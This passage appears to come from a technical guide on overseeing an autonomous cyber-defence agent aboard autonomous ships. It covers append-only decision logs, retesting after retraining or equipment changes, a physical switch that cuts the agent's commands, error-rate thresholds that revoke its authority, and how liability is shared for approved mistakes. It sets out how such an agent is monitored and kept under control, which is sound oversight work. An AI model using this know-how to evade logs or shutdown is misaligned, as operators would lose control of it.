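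The IMO code sets a minimum of 30 days for keeping logs on autonomous ships. That is too short for a defensive agent, because an intruder may stay hidden for months. E26 also requires the owner to show at the first annual survey that the crew handled any incidents according to plan, and the surveyor can ask for such evidence in later years. Keeping a full year of logs is practical. An agent making ten decisions a second, like those in the convoy study, makes about 315 million a year. At 500 bytes each, the log would be about 160 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive. The drive should let the agent add new entries but prevent the agent, or an intruder who controls it, from altering old ones.

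### Changes that require new tests

| Change | What could go wrong | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New or replaced equipment | The agent acts on the wrong device, or does not know what depends on the new one | The engineers' analysis of that device, then the network-change and backup-equipment tests |
| Retrained policy | Good behaviour in the old version disappears | The whole checklist |
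| New alert source or detection rules | The same alert no longer means the same thing | Ordinary days and all levels of alert quality |
| New masks or approval rules | The agent can take an action that used to be impossible | Every newly permitted action, on an emulator and a proxy |
| New middleware | A correct choice becomes a wrong command | Every command, including its reversal |
| Less spare cooling or power capacity | A previously harmless restart causes overheating | Time limits and restart limits |
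| New console or message | Operators miss more wrong recommendations | The operator test |

A changed alert source is the easiest of these to overlook, because the agent's own files stay the same. In the earlier example, three alerts in a row made a console 61 per cent likely to be infected. If new detection rules double the false alert rate from 3 to 6 per cent, three alerts in a row make infection only about 16 per cent likely. An agent still using the old rates would calculate 61 per cent and might isolate a console that is probably healthy.

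A retrained policy needs to go through the whole checklist again because training the same way does not produce the same agent, as Rice and colleagues found when they retrained KEEP. The agent also should not keep learning aboard, because after its first update the ship would no longer be running the version that passed the tests. CISA and its partners advise owners to keep refining AI models with new OT data and to validate them in simulation before deployment. Developers can do both by training ashore and releasing each new policy as a separate version.

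Before the full tests, developers can replay logged situations through the old and new versions. If the two versions choose the same action in 9,900 of 10,000 situations, engineers can concentrate on the 100 where they differ. The full tests are still needed because a replay cannot show what would have happened after a different choice.

The IMO code calls for an additional survey after major changes, including software updates that may affect compatibility, security or stability, and for a new risk assessment of whatever has changed. Under E26, the owner must have a process for managing changes. For remote updates, the software supplier must confirm beforehand that the update has been tested, and the crew must be able to abort the work and return to a previous safe configuration. However, a previous PPO policy will not run if a refit has added devices, so the only safe configuration to return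 to may be one without the agent.

Full retesting takes time, which is a problem if the new version defends against an attack that is already spreading. The owner could install it before retesting is complete, limit it to recommending actions, and allow it to take them once it passes.

### Switching the agent off

The crew need a way to stop the agent from sending commands while it continues to monitor and advise. A physical switch on the command connection is better than a button on a console, since an intruder may control the console. The switch should sound an alarm when somebody uses it, because an intruder on board would also want to block the agent's commands.

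Switching the agent off does not undo what it has already done. If it has blocked traffic to the chilled water controller, the block may stay in place with no software left to lift it. The crew therefore need a list of active blocks, stored outside the agent, and a way to remove each one by hand. Lifting all the blocks automatically would be risky during a real attack.

The owner can also use performance thresholds to withdraw authority from the agent. Suppose tests predict one needless isolation every two months, and the owner sets the agent to return to approval mode after three in a calendar month. If the mistakes are independent, an agent performing as expected would reach three in about 1.4 per cent of months, or roughly once in six years. If the rate rose to four a month, the chance of reaching the threshold in the first month would be about 76 per cent. Somebody has to review each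 isolation promptly, because the agent cannot reliably count its own mistakes.

### Responsibility for an approved mistake

Suppose an engineer approves isolating the chilled water controller because of suspicious commands. The pump stops, the electronics overheat, and the commands turn out to have come from a technician. None of the rules and guidance above settles how the engineer, the owner and the supplier share responsibility for the damage.

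The IMO code makes the master responsible for the safe operation of an autonomous ship at all times, but also requires software to be traceable to the organisations that develop, deploy or operate it. CISA and its partners tell owners to define everyone's role in advance, partly to avoid confusion over liability. Who pays for a loss will depend on the contracts, the country's law and who suffered it.

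The owner can still assign responsibilities in advance, both within the company and in its contracts. A fair arrangement would hold each party responsible for the information and decisions it controlled.

| Why the isolation was wrong | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| The engineer knew the other pump was in pieces and approved anyway | The engineer, with allowance for training and time pressure |
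| The message listed the other pump as available because nobody had updated the records | The owner |
| The agent mistook maintenance for an attack, about as often as the tests predicted | Whoever accepted that error rate |
| The agent makes this mistake far more often than the supplier's tests indicated | The supplier |
| Somebody changed the detection rules without retesting | Whoever authorised the change |

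Under this arrangement, engineers are still responsible for the checks they can make, such as whether the ship can spare the pump. This partly answers the objection that they will approve anything if they are not responsible for the result. Holding them responsible for the diagnosis as well would probably make them reject more recommendations, including correct ones. In the narrow-channel example, a small rise in wrong rejections made asking the operator the worse choice.

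Investigators can apply this arrangement only if the log records what the engineer saw. If the entry read only "approved, 02:14", the blame would fall on the engineer by default, even if the message had wrongly stated that the pump would keep running.
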